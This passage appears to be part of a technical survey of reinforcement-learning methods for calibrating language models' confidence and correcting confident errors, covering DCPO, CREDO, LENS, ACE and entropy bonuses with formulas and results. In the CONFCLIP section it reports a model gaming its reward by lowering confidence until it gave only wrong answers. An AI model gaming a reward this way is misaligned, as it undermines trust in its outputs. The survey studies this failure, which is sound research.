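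Their mathematics results, with right-or-wrong rewards and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, are much weaker. Raising the weight of the calibration term from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered ECE from 0.491 to 0.464 and accuracy from 44.6% to 43.4%. This trade-off appeared even though the theorem rules out the two terms pushing in conflicting directions in this setting. The researchers attribute it to the terms pushing the same way, which acts like a higher learning rate and can make the training steps too large.

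### How DCPO separates the two goals

Ma and colleagues' method changes GRPO in four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. The answer gets the usual right-or-wrong reward and advantage.
3. The confidence earns a separate reward, the negative of its distance from a target, which gets its own advantage. The target is halfway between the response's own result and the group's success rate.
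4. A mask applies the answer's advantage only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence advantage only to the confidence tokens.

Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, so the group's success rate is 0.25. The confidence target is 0.625 after a right answer and 0.125 after a wrong one. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 gets a confidence reward of −0.775, but this affects only the tokens for "0.9". The mask also removes the direct incentive to fail on purpose, because the confidence reward doesn't apply to the answer tokens.

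The group's success rate is a steadier target than a single result. If the model solves a problem 25% of the time, single results jump between 0 and 1, while the average of eight has one-eighth of the variance. But the group rate is the same for every response, so it can't by itself teach the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. DCPO's ECE was 0.209 with only the group rate and 0.138 with only individual results, but accuracy fell to 58.7% with only individual results. The mixture gave an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%. The confidence target's effect on accuracy is surprising, given the mask. The two kinds of token share the model's parameters, so the mask can't separate them completely, though some of the difference may be noise.

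Averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO lowered ECE for stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.128, and RLCR lowered it to 0.139. DCPO was only slightly better calibrated than RLCR, but its accuracy was 4.3 points higher and matched GRPO's. When the researchers stopped separating the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

DCPO's accuracy held up when other groups tested it, but its calibration held up only partly. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests, its ECE was 0.122, compared with 0.145 for RLCR and 0.315 for the right-or-wrong reward. In Fan and colleagues' tests, its ECE was 0.217, worse than both RLCR (0.159) and plain GRPO (0.199).

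One weakness is that DCPO penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which encourages exaggeration even with mixed targets. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right, and the targets are 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 0.7, but only 0.15 if it states 0.85.

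### Confidence levels that the model never tries

A calibration reward can only act on confidence values that the model states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any calibration training. In all three models, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones. The researchers call this starting distribution the *confidence prior*.

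They prove that the update for any confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient on that value's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where $u_i$ is the value's expected reward and $\bar u$ is the policy's average. Imagine a model that is right 40% of the time but states 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.4 in the other 1%. With the Brier score, stating 0.4 is clearly better, yet its gradient is only 0.0025. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.0625, about 25 times larger. In a group of eight rollouts, the better value wouldn't appear at all 92% of the time. This is an exploration problem in the confidence report itself, separate from whether the model explores different answers.

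RLCR does not fully solve overconfidence. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B was 39% less accurate on the MinervaMath benchmark than on Math500, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. The model had mostly shifted probability among a few confidence values it used often.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, which fine-tunes the model on examples before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 of the model's responses to each question and replace the confidence in each response with a target, again halfway between the response's own result and the question's success rate. They draw equal numbers of examples for each target value because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to copy its mistakes.

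CalibSFT was tested with five calibration methods on 16 benchmarks. With RLCR, it lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. With DCPO, it lowered ECE on general questions from 0.324 to 0.173. Averaged over the five methods, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 on general questions. CalibSFT alone left mathematics accuracy slightly below the untrained model's, so the extra worked solutions don't explain the gain by themselves.

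### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, computes confidence from token probabilities instead of sampling a number. It adds two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one meaning high confidence and one meaning low. After the model writes its answer and a short analysis of what might be wrong, CREDO divides the probability of the high-confidence token by the sum of the two tokens' probabilities. If the high-confidence token has probability 0.6 and the low-confidence token 0.2, the confidence is 0.75.

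When a model samples "0.9" as text, the trainer can only make that choice more or less likely. CREDO instead measures confidence as one token's share of the combined probability of two tokens. This share varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so the trainer can calculate exactly how to move it towards the target. CREDO minimises the squared gap between this share and the same kind of mixed target that DCPO uses. Both the two tokens and the direct training seem necessary. ECE on mathematics was 0.094 with the full method, 0.262 when the researchers kept the two tokens but trained them by reward, and 0.251 when they trained directly on the probabilities of ordinary digits.

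CREDO also uses confidence to decide which answers deserve more attention. It measures how far each response's confidence was from its result, and gives a larger weight to the answer's advantage when that gap is above the group's average. A confident mistake therefore gets a stronger push downwards, and an unexpected success a stronger push upwards. These are the mathematics results from one run at each size of Qwen3:

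| Parameters | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, CREDO | ECE, GRPO | ECE, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 46.0% | 51.4% | 0.391 | 0.115 |
| 4 billion | 66.0% | 68.9% | 0.221 | 0.116 |
| 8 billion | 71.7% | 75.3% | 0.174 | 0.094 |

Without the extra weighting, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 72.1% on mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% on code. Adding the weighting to RLCR or DCPO didn't produce gains as large or consistent, perhaps because their sampled numbers take few values.

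### Prospective Hindsight

*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method from Salesforce that has no calibration reward. Before each response is scored, the model is shown the response and asked whether it will succeed. The model can predict success, predict failure or say that it is uncertain, and it earns no reward for the prediction. If it predicts the wrong outcome, the trainer multiplies that response's contribution to the update by $1 + \alpha$, so with $\alpha = 1$ the response counts double.

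They trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions and tool use with SDPO, a method that uses feedback on each answer to turn the model into its own teacher. To check whether the choice of responses mattered, they also tried giving the extra weight to random responses and to all failures. Accuracy is the average over training, and the overconfident-failure rate is the share of predicted successes that failed, measured at the end:

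| Extra weight on | Science: accuracy | Science: overconfident failures | Tool use: accuracy | Tool use: overconfident failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0% | 34.2% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| Random responses | 65.4% | 33.3% | 58.2% | 36.3% |
| All failures | 65.1% | 25.0% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Surprises, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 65.7% | 20.9% | 57.3% | 36.2% |
| Surprises, $\alpha = 1$ | 64.0% | 23.9% | 58.2% | 33.6% |

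The random control reached almost the same accuracy, so surprise explains little of the accuracy gains. The drop in overconfident failures on science questions seems to depend on which responses get the weight, although weighting all failures produced most of that drop. The researchers report similar improvements with the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

They also used GRPO to train an assistant that talks with a simulated user. With $\alpha = 1$, the overconfident-failure rate fell from 5.3% to 3.1%, and the average task score rose by 7.2 points. With $\alpha = 2$, the rate fell further, to 2.5%, but only because the model predicted failure almost every time. Its predictions were right 84.0% of the time, down from 87.8% with $\alpha = 1$.

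### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Calibration learned on one subject may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues, who developed TTCL (test-time calibration learning), trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and tested it on NQ, a set of factual questions. The trained model's ECE was 0.730, not much better than the untrained model's 0.873.

TTCL trains the model further on the new questions without giving it the answers. The model samples 32 responses to each question. TTCL treats the most common answer as correct and sets the confidence target for each answer to its share of the samples. Like DCPO, it rewards the answer and the confidence separately. If the targets came from the current samples, the model could drift towards giving the same wrong answer every time with full confidence. TTCL therefore takes the targets from a stored record of earlier answers, which it updates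 by only 1% after each pass through the questions. On NQ, this lowered ECE from 0.730 to 0.290 and raised accuracy from 12.6% to 15.0%.

In one ablation, training with only the calibration reward gave a low ECE but clearly reduced accuracy, while training with only the correctness reward preserved accuracy but left calibration poor. Avoiding a trade-off therefore seems to require some reward for correctness throughout training. *RL-ARC* (2026), which has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer, aims more modestly to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy".

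### Better answers or better labels

A model can become calibrated without changing its answers, by lowering its confidence in the wrong ones. Fan and colleagues tested something close to this by training a model with plain GRPO and adding a separate output that learned to predict whether each answer was right, without affecting the reward for answers. The model's ECE on mathematics was 0.106 and its AUROC 0.902, nearly as good as CREDO's 0.094 and 0.933. Its accuracy was 70.2%, about the same as for GRPO alone. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from estimating confidence in the answers rather than changing them.

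Ma and colleagues ran a similar experiment but concluded instead that GRPO had distorted the model's internal representations, because their added classifier reduced ECE only to 0.271. But their classifier was a small network whose only input was token probabilities. Fan and colleagues' result suggests that the information was still in the model and that the classifier couldn't access it.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) supports the labelling view. It describes calibration training as shifting probability among responses the model could already produce, and finds that the signal separating right from wrong answers exists before this training. It also reports that the training suppresses overconfident errors, which the paper defines as wrong answers with a confidence above 0.5. A model can therefore remove such an error by giving the same wrong answer with a confidence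 of 0.4.

The best evidence that answers changed comes from CREDO, where giving extra weight to surprising results raised accuracy by about three points on mathematics and four on code. This shows only that the model made fewer errors in total. Telling whether it corrected its most confident mistakes or easier ones would require comparing its answers to individual problems before and after training.

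Confidence labels are still useful to a user who can set aside doubtful answers. When Fan and colleagues kept only the 80% of mathematics answers with the highest confidence, 96.2% of CREDO's were right, compared with 91.5% for GRPO and 91.0% for RLCR. Part of that lead comes from CREDO's higher overall accuracy. CREDO also offered 372 possible cut-off points, while RLCR offered only 15 because it used few distinct confidence values.

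## Confident errors that training fails to correct

Most of the methods in the last section change how confident a model is in its answers. GRPO relies on negative advantages to make wrong answers rarer, and a wrong answer gets one only when its group also contains a right answer. If a model makes a mistake nearly every time, few groups contain a right answer.

### Groups with no right answer

Suppose each rollout for a problem has the same chance of being wrong. The table shows how often every rollout in a group is wrong, so that all the advantages are zero:

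| Chance that one rollout is wrong | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 0.3% | about 0% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

With groups of eight, a problem the model gets wrong 99% of the time produces an update about once in 13 groups. If this error rate doesn't change over ten passes through the problems, the model never samples a right answer to 45% of such problems.

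A high error rate doesn't always mean the model is confident in its errors. In 100 attempts, it might give the same wrong answer 99 times, or 99 different wrong answers. GRPO makes no update in either case.

In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with 16 rollouts each. Every rollout was wrong in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. DAPO filters out these all-wrong groups, so it does not correct their errors. Other researchers give hard problems more rollouts, or compare rewards with a baseline other than the group's own mean.

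### Penalising confident mistakes

Feng and colleagues' own remedy, Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples (LENS), gives wrong answers different rewards according to the model's confidence in them. They start from a multiple-choice question with six options, two of them right. One ideal policy would choose each right option half the time. If the policy gives an option probability $\pi$, they therefore read $\pi/0.5$ as its estimate that the option is right. Fitting these estimates to the checker's verdicts by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, leads to this reward for a wrong answer:

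$$-\frac{\pi}{D-\pi}$$

Here $D$ is 0.5, the probability the ideal policy assigns to each right option. A wrong option with probability 0.1 gets −0.25, and one with probability 0.4 gets −4.

For long responses, LENS replaces $\pi$ with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In an all-wrong group, it sets $D$ to twice the highest of these values, so the most confident response gets a penalty of 1. It then divides the penalties by the group size, subtracts their mean, and gives the group a quarter of the usual weight.

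The table shows results on MATH from one training run per method. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.9% | 82.8% |
| LENS in mixed groups only | 57.4% | 83.2% |
| LENS in all-wrong groups only | 58.1% | 83.4% |
| LENS in both | 58.6% | 83.4% |

Most of the gain came from the all-wrong groups, which is surprising because the published formula gives them tiny advantages. With 16 rollouts, none can exceed 0.016 after weighting, while plain GRPO gives each wrong answer −0.26 when one of the 16 is right. LENS also raised average pass@1 from 54.1% to 56.6% in two further runs on a different mix of problems, which makes it less likely that the gain was due to chance.

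LENS still can't correct a model that writes exactly the same wrong response every time. All the penalties would be equal, so subtracting their mean would leave zero.

### How a wrong answer gets a positive advantage

Subtracting the mean can also reinforce wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, any answer with a reward above the group's mean still gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely.

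A reward for correct formatting can make ordinary GRPO reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, but one puts its answer in the required box and gets a reward of 0.1. The mean reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so this rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only right answer in a group of eight would get. Without standard-deviation normalisation, the formatted wrong answer would get +0.09 and the lone right answer +0.88.

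In larger groups, a wrong rollout can receive an above-average reward even when another rollout is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and correct formatting earns 0.1. If one of 16 rollouts is right, and only that rollout and one wrong one have the correct format, the mean reward is (1.1 + 0.1)/16 = 0.075, which is below the wrong rollout's 0.1.

The problem should fade as the model learns the format, because the rewards in an all-wrong group are then equal again. But a bonus that keeps varying between responses, such as the exploration bonus some researchers add for surprising responses, can keep favouring some wrong answers throughout training.

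Penalties based on confidence can have the same effect. In *CONFCLIP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) multiply a reward of 1 or −1 by the model's confidence, again the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If seven wrong answers have a confidence of 0.9 and one has 0.8, the least confident answer gets an advantage of +2.65. When they tried this without limits, the model learned to reduce the penalty by lowering its confidence instead of answering correctly, and it soon produced only wrong answers, with confidence several orders of magnitude lower than normal.

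To prevent the collapse, they counted any confidence below 0.8 as 0.8, so the model gained nothing by going lower. With this limit, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 64.3% on MATH, compared with 63.1% for GRPO. LENS instead keeps the advantages in all-wrong groups small and does not divide them by their standard deviation.

### Weak penalties on long answers

Even when a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, GRPO can correct it only weakly if the response is long, because the objective averages over the tokens in each response. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, each token has a weight of −0.0058 in a 100-token response and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token response. A mistaken step in the longer response therefore gets a tenth of the correction.

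Among right answers, training instead favors short responses, because each of their tokens gets a larger push. Liu and colleagues call this the response-level length bias. They also found it in five popular implementations of PPO, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it. Their Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the response's length, so tokens in long and short responses get the same weight.

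"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH. GRPO's responses kept getting longer even after its reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and its wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter than GRPO's.

*R²PO* (2026) found a smaller effect after 100 steps of GRPO. On 100 school word problems, the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on wrong responses contributed to longer outputs.

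*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong across six mathematics benchmarks, but this doesn't prove the bias, perhaps because harder problems need more working. Liu and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because it changes the training method. It shows that GRPO corrects long mistakes weakly, but not that it makes the model more confident in them, because they measured only length.

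### Weak penalties on confident tokens

A penalty also has little effect on a token that the model is almost certain to write. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the change in a sampled token's logit is scaled by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With an advantage of −0.58, and ignoring length normalization, the change is proportional to −0.29 for a token with probability 0.5 and only −0.0058 for one with probability 0.99.

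Zhu and colleagues consider this protection useful because many high-probability tokens in a wrong answer are ordinary grammar, which training shouldn't damage. But a mistaken step gets the same protection if the model assigns it a high probability.

A correct rollout that takes a different token at the same point corrects a confident error far more effectively than penalties on wrong rollouts. Suppose seven of eight rollouts contain the wrong token, which has a probability of 0.99, and the eighth contains the right one. The seven penalties lower the wrong token's logit by 7 × 0.38 × 0.01 = 0.03. Rewarding the right token lowers it by another 2.65 × 0.99 = 2.62. Nearly all the correction comes from the one correct rollout, so heavier penalties in all-wrong groups can't fully replace it.

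### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

If the model's success rate on a problem falls to zero, every group is all wrong and the problem gives no further updates. The average success rate can still rise. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and the other never:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 97% |
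| After training | 45% | 50% |

For a single problem, pass@1 and pass@32 always rise or fall together. Their averages across problems can move in opposite directions only when the model improves on some problems and gets worse on others.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR did better than their base models in mathematics, code and visual reasoning when given one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

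With so many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They concluded that RLVR made existing solutions easier to sample but didn't add new ones.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training favours answers that already work and may narrow the model, while longer training can bring in new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that, in the same run, some problems the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable as training continued. Pass@256 fell overall, which hid the gains. Training only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts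 raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. The researchers presumably chose these problems using separate rollouts, since a group with no successes gives no update.

These results weaken the claim that RLVR can't teach a model anything new, but they support the claim that it makes the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends concentrating on the best answer for easy problems and keeping more variety for problems at the edge of the model's ability.

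Outside help can also supply the missing right answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit, then continues with reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) nevertheless argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. That loss doesn't always show up in a benchmark average. For example, in Zhu and colleagues' tests on the 2025 AIME, GRPO raised pass@1 from 6.1% to 10.3% and pass@256 from 46.7% to 50.0%.

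Pass@k doesn't measure confidence, however, because it ignores whether the wrong answers agree.

### Learning only from wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues tested whether rewarding right answers causes the narrowing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH in separate runs, using only the right rollouts in one and only the wrong rollouts in another:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
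| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right rollouts only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Training only on wrong rollouts almost matched GRPO's accuracy and kept the base model's pass@256. Rewarding one correct response lowers the probability of every other response, including other correct ones. Penalising a wrong response spreads its probability among the alternatives, in proportion to how likely they already are. The penalty helps only if the model already gives good alternatives a reasonable probability, which Qwen models often do in mathematics.

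Zhu and colleagues then combined the two, giving right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. This method, Weighted-REINFORCE, reached 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256. It has no group baseline, so all-wrong groups also produce updates.

GRPO-style training gives all wrong answers the same reward, but some may be more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier evidence that near misses are more useful than random mistakes, and trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

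### ACE and overconfident errors

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, blame the narrowing on wrong answers that become more likely during training. They measure this with a *confidence shift*, the logarithm of how much more likely a response is under the trained policy than under the reference model:

$$c = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

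Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the whole response. Xu and colleagues sort wrong rollouts into three kinds:

- *Overconfident errors* have a positive $c$, so they have become more likely.
- *Exploratory errors* have a $c$ near zero, so their probability has hardly changed.
- *Self-correcting errors* have a negative $c$, so they are already becoming less likely.

This meaning of "overconfident" is narrower than the usual one. If the reference model and the trained model both give a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, $c$ is zero. A response whose probability has risen from one in a billion to two in a billion has a positive $c$, although the model almost never writes it.

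Their method, the Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty (ACE), multiplies each wrong rollout's advantage by

$$1 + \alpha\log(1+e^c).$$

The logarithm is the *Softplus* function, a smooth curve that is close to zero for very negative $c$ and close to $c$ for large positive $c$. With the default $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is 3.13 times its usual size at $c = 2$, 1.69 times at $c = 0$ and 1.05 times at $c = -3$. Correct rollouts keep their ordinary advantages. When every rollout in a group is wrong, the advantages are all zero, so ACE has no effect.

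Xu and colleagues trained three models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows pass@32:

| Model | Test | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 93.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | 90.6% | 88.6% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 19.6% | 29.8% | 32.4% |
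| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 84.8% | 79.3% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 10.8% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

ACE beat GRPO in every row. On MATH-500, it more than reversed the narrowing for both Qwen models, but Llama stayed below its base model. GRPO hadn't narrowed either Qwen model on AIME 2025 at 32 attempts, so ACE's gain there can't come from reversing it. ACE's 2.7-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on that test amounts to less than one of the 30 problems. The MATH-500 results are more reliable because they average five training runs.

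For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO alone scored 94.6% on MATH-500, slightly better than GRPO with ACE. Adding ACE raised DAPO's score to 96.1%. Xu and colleagues didn't measure ECE or AUROC, so we don't know whether ACE improves calibration.

### Does ACE single out confident errors?

Xu and colleagues argue that GRPO reinforces some errors, which then displace correct answers. As evidence, they sampled wrong answers from the two Qwen models during training and found that a substantial share had a positive $c$ under GRPO. ACE kept this share lower at every checkpoint.

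The way they collected the answers makes a positive $c$ likely, however. Responses that have become more likely appear more often in samples from the trained policy. Averaged over everything that policy writes, $c$ equals its KL divergence from the reference model, which can't be negative. The same selection can affect wrong answers even when training reduces the total number of errors:

| Wrong response | Reference model | Trained model | Sign of $c$ |
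|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.24 | positive |
| B | 0.20 | 0.21 | positive |
| C | 0.20 | 0.09 | negative |
| D | 0.20 | 0.06 | negative |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.60 | |

The trained model makes fewer errors, but A and B account for 0.45/0.60 = 75% of its wrong samples, so that share of its errors is overconfident by Xu and colleagues' measure. If they had sampled wrong answers from the reference model instead, the share would be 50%. ACE may lower the share simply by keeping the policy closer to the reference model.

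Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, tracked the same log ratio for right and wrong rollouts. Right rollouts had the higher average, and the gap widened during training, reaching 0.27 for Qwen3-4B and 0.56 for Phi-4-mini. Training therefore favoured right answers on average, but a minority of wrong answers could still have gained probability.

There is also a problem with how strongly ACE distinguishes between errors, because in practice Xu and colleagues divide $c$ by the number of tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token response has a $c$ of 20, which makes it about 485 million times more likely than under the reference model. After the division, $c$ is 0.02 and the penalty is 1.70 times its usual size, compared with 1.68 times for a response of the same length with a $c$ of −20. With values this small, ACE would be close to a uniform 69% increase in every penalty. A response would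 reach the threefold penalty at $c = 2$ only if its tokens were, on average, about 7.4 times more likely than under the reference model.

One of Xu and colleagues' tests suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They replaced Softplus with a function that adds no penalty when $c$ is zero or negative, so it can't produce a uniform increase. If the length-adjusted $c$ were always tiny, this version should have performed almost exactly like GRPO, but pass@32 on MATH-500 rose from 91.3% to 93.1%. Softplus reached 94.3%, and the extra 1.2 points could come from the uniform increase. Perhaps the shifts were larger than in the example, since the learning rate for this model was ten times the one for Llama.

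The obvious control is to run GRPO with every negative advantage multiplied by 1.69, but Xu and colleagues didn't do this. Weighted-REINFORCE is the closest substitute. Zhu and colleagues tested it on the same base model, though with different training problems and the full MATH test set. These are the pass@32 results:

| Training | Zhu and colleagues, MATH | Zhu and colleagues, AIME 2025 | Xu and colleagues, MATH-500 | Xu and colleagues, AIME 2025 |
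|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 26.5% | 93.5% | 26.7% |
| GRPO | 92.3% | 32.8% | 91.3% | 33.7% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 94.1% | 34.6% | – | – |
| GRPO with ACE | – | – | 94.3% | 36.4% |

Weighted-REINFORCE, which does not use confidence, gained 1.8 points over GRPO on both tests, while ACE gained 3.0 and 2.7. A general shift of weight towards wrong answers might therefore account for more than half of ACE's benefit. The comparison is rough because Weighted-REINFORCE also removes the group baseline and changes the relative weights far more than ACE does.

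### How an error can grow without a reward

A wrong response can become more likely even if it gets a negative advantage every time the policy samples it. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, so a correct response also reinforces the steps it has in common with wrong ones.

Take the earlier problem of counting the multiples of 3 or 5 below 100, where forgetting to subtract the overlap gives the wrong answer 52. Suppose four of eight rollouts start well by counting the multiples of each number, but only two of them remember to subtract the overlap. The other four use a method that fails. The two right rollouts each get an advantage of +1.73, and the six wrong ones each get −0.58. Ignoring length, the advantages for the good start add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.31, so training reinforces it even though half the rollouts that used it were wrong.

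Over many updates, the probabilities might change like this:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good start | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Forgets to subtract, after a good start | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Right answer, 46 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Wrong answer, 52 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The model has gotten better at avoiding the mistake, and its accuracy has more than doubled. But it gives the wrong answer 52 more often because it more often reaches the point where the mistake is possible. ACE would count these responses as overconfident errors and would penalize them more heavily, including their sound first steps.

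Updates on other problems can also affect an error, because all problems share the model's parameters. If the model learns to add two counts on problems where the sets don't overlap, it may wrongly add them where the sets do overlap. The habit can also earn full reward when bad reasoning happens to give the right answer.

Such effects build up when they push the model in the same direction. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) measured this for a related kind of training, in which the model's most common answer is treated as correct even when it is wrong. The resulting errors were mostly specific to individual problems and largely cancelled out across a batch, but over the nine steps measured they still accumulated slightly faster than random drift would predict. According to the paper, errors are more likely to build up when the model has the same misconception about many problems, or when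 training repeats the same problems enough times for their errors to add up.

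## Exploration bonuses and what they do to confidence

GRPO corrects a confident mistake mainly when another rollout takes a different path and gets the right answer, so the policy has to keep sampling different paths. Training tends to reduce that variety. Many researchers try to preserve it with an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for varied or unfamiliar responses. Some of these bonuses may also make a model less confident in its errors, but they can reward bad answers too.

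### Entropy collapse

*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. For the next token, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Two tokens with probability 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. *Entropy collapse* is a fast fall in this number during training. *EEPO* (2025) reports that GRPO's entropy collapsed within the first few steps on MATH, even with an entropy bonus.

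Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, traced the entropy collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so rewarding correct rollouts makes those tokens even more likely. Entropy was apparently about 0.37 before training. It ended at 0.015 when the researchers left out tokens with negative advantages, and at 0.88 when they left out those with positive advantages. Stronger penalties on errors should therefore slow the collapse, and Xu and colleagues found that ACE preserved more entropy early in training.

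*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) argues instead that positive rewards sustain the useful variety in successful reasoning, while negative rewards prune the noise in failed attempts. Both accounts could be right if total entropy and useful variety don't rise and fall together.

The loss of variety also spreads to problems that the model has never solved. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the different final answers that a model sampled during training. On questions the model had not yet answered correctly, it gave fewer different answers than the untrained model did in the same number of samples. Such questions give GRPO no reward to learn from, so the narrowing must come from training on other questions. A model's samples may therefore start to agree on a wrong answer that was never rewarded.

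### Entropy bonuses

The simplest remedy adds $\alpha H$ to the training objective, where $H$ is the average entropy and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. This can't single out confident mistakes, because entropy depends on the whole next-token distribution, not on the token the policy chose. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever one the policy writes. The bonus therefore lowers the probability of the 0.9 token by the same amount whether that token is right or wrong.

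*SAGE* (2026) derives the best policy when the objective has both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\Big).$$

Raising $\alpha$ flattens the policy everywhere. Suppose there are three possible responses, a right answer earns 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5:

| Response | Reference model | Best policy, no bonus | Best policy, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
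|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Wrong, the model's favourite | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Wrong, rare | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

With the bonus, the policy spreads its errors more evenly across wrong answers, but it also gives its most common wrong answer more often.

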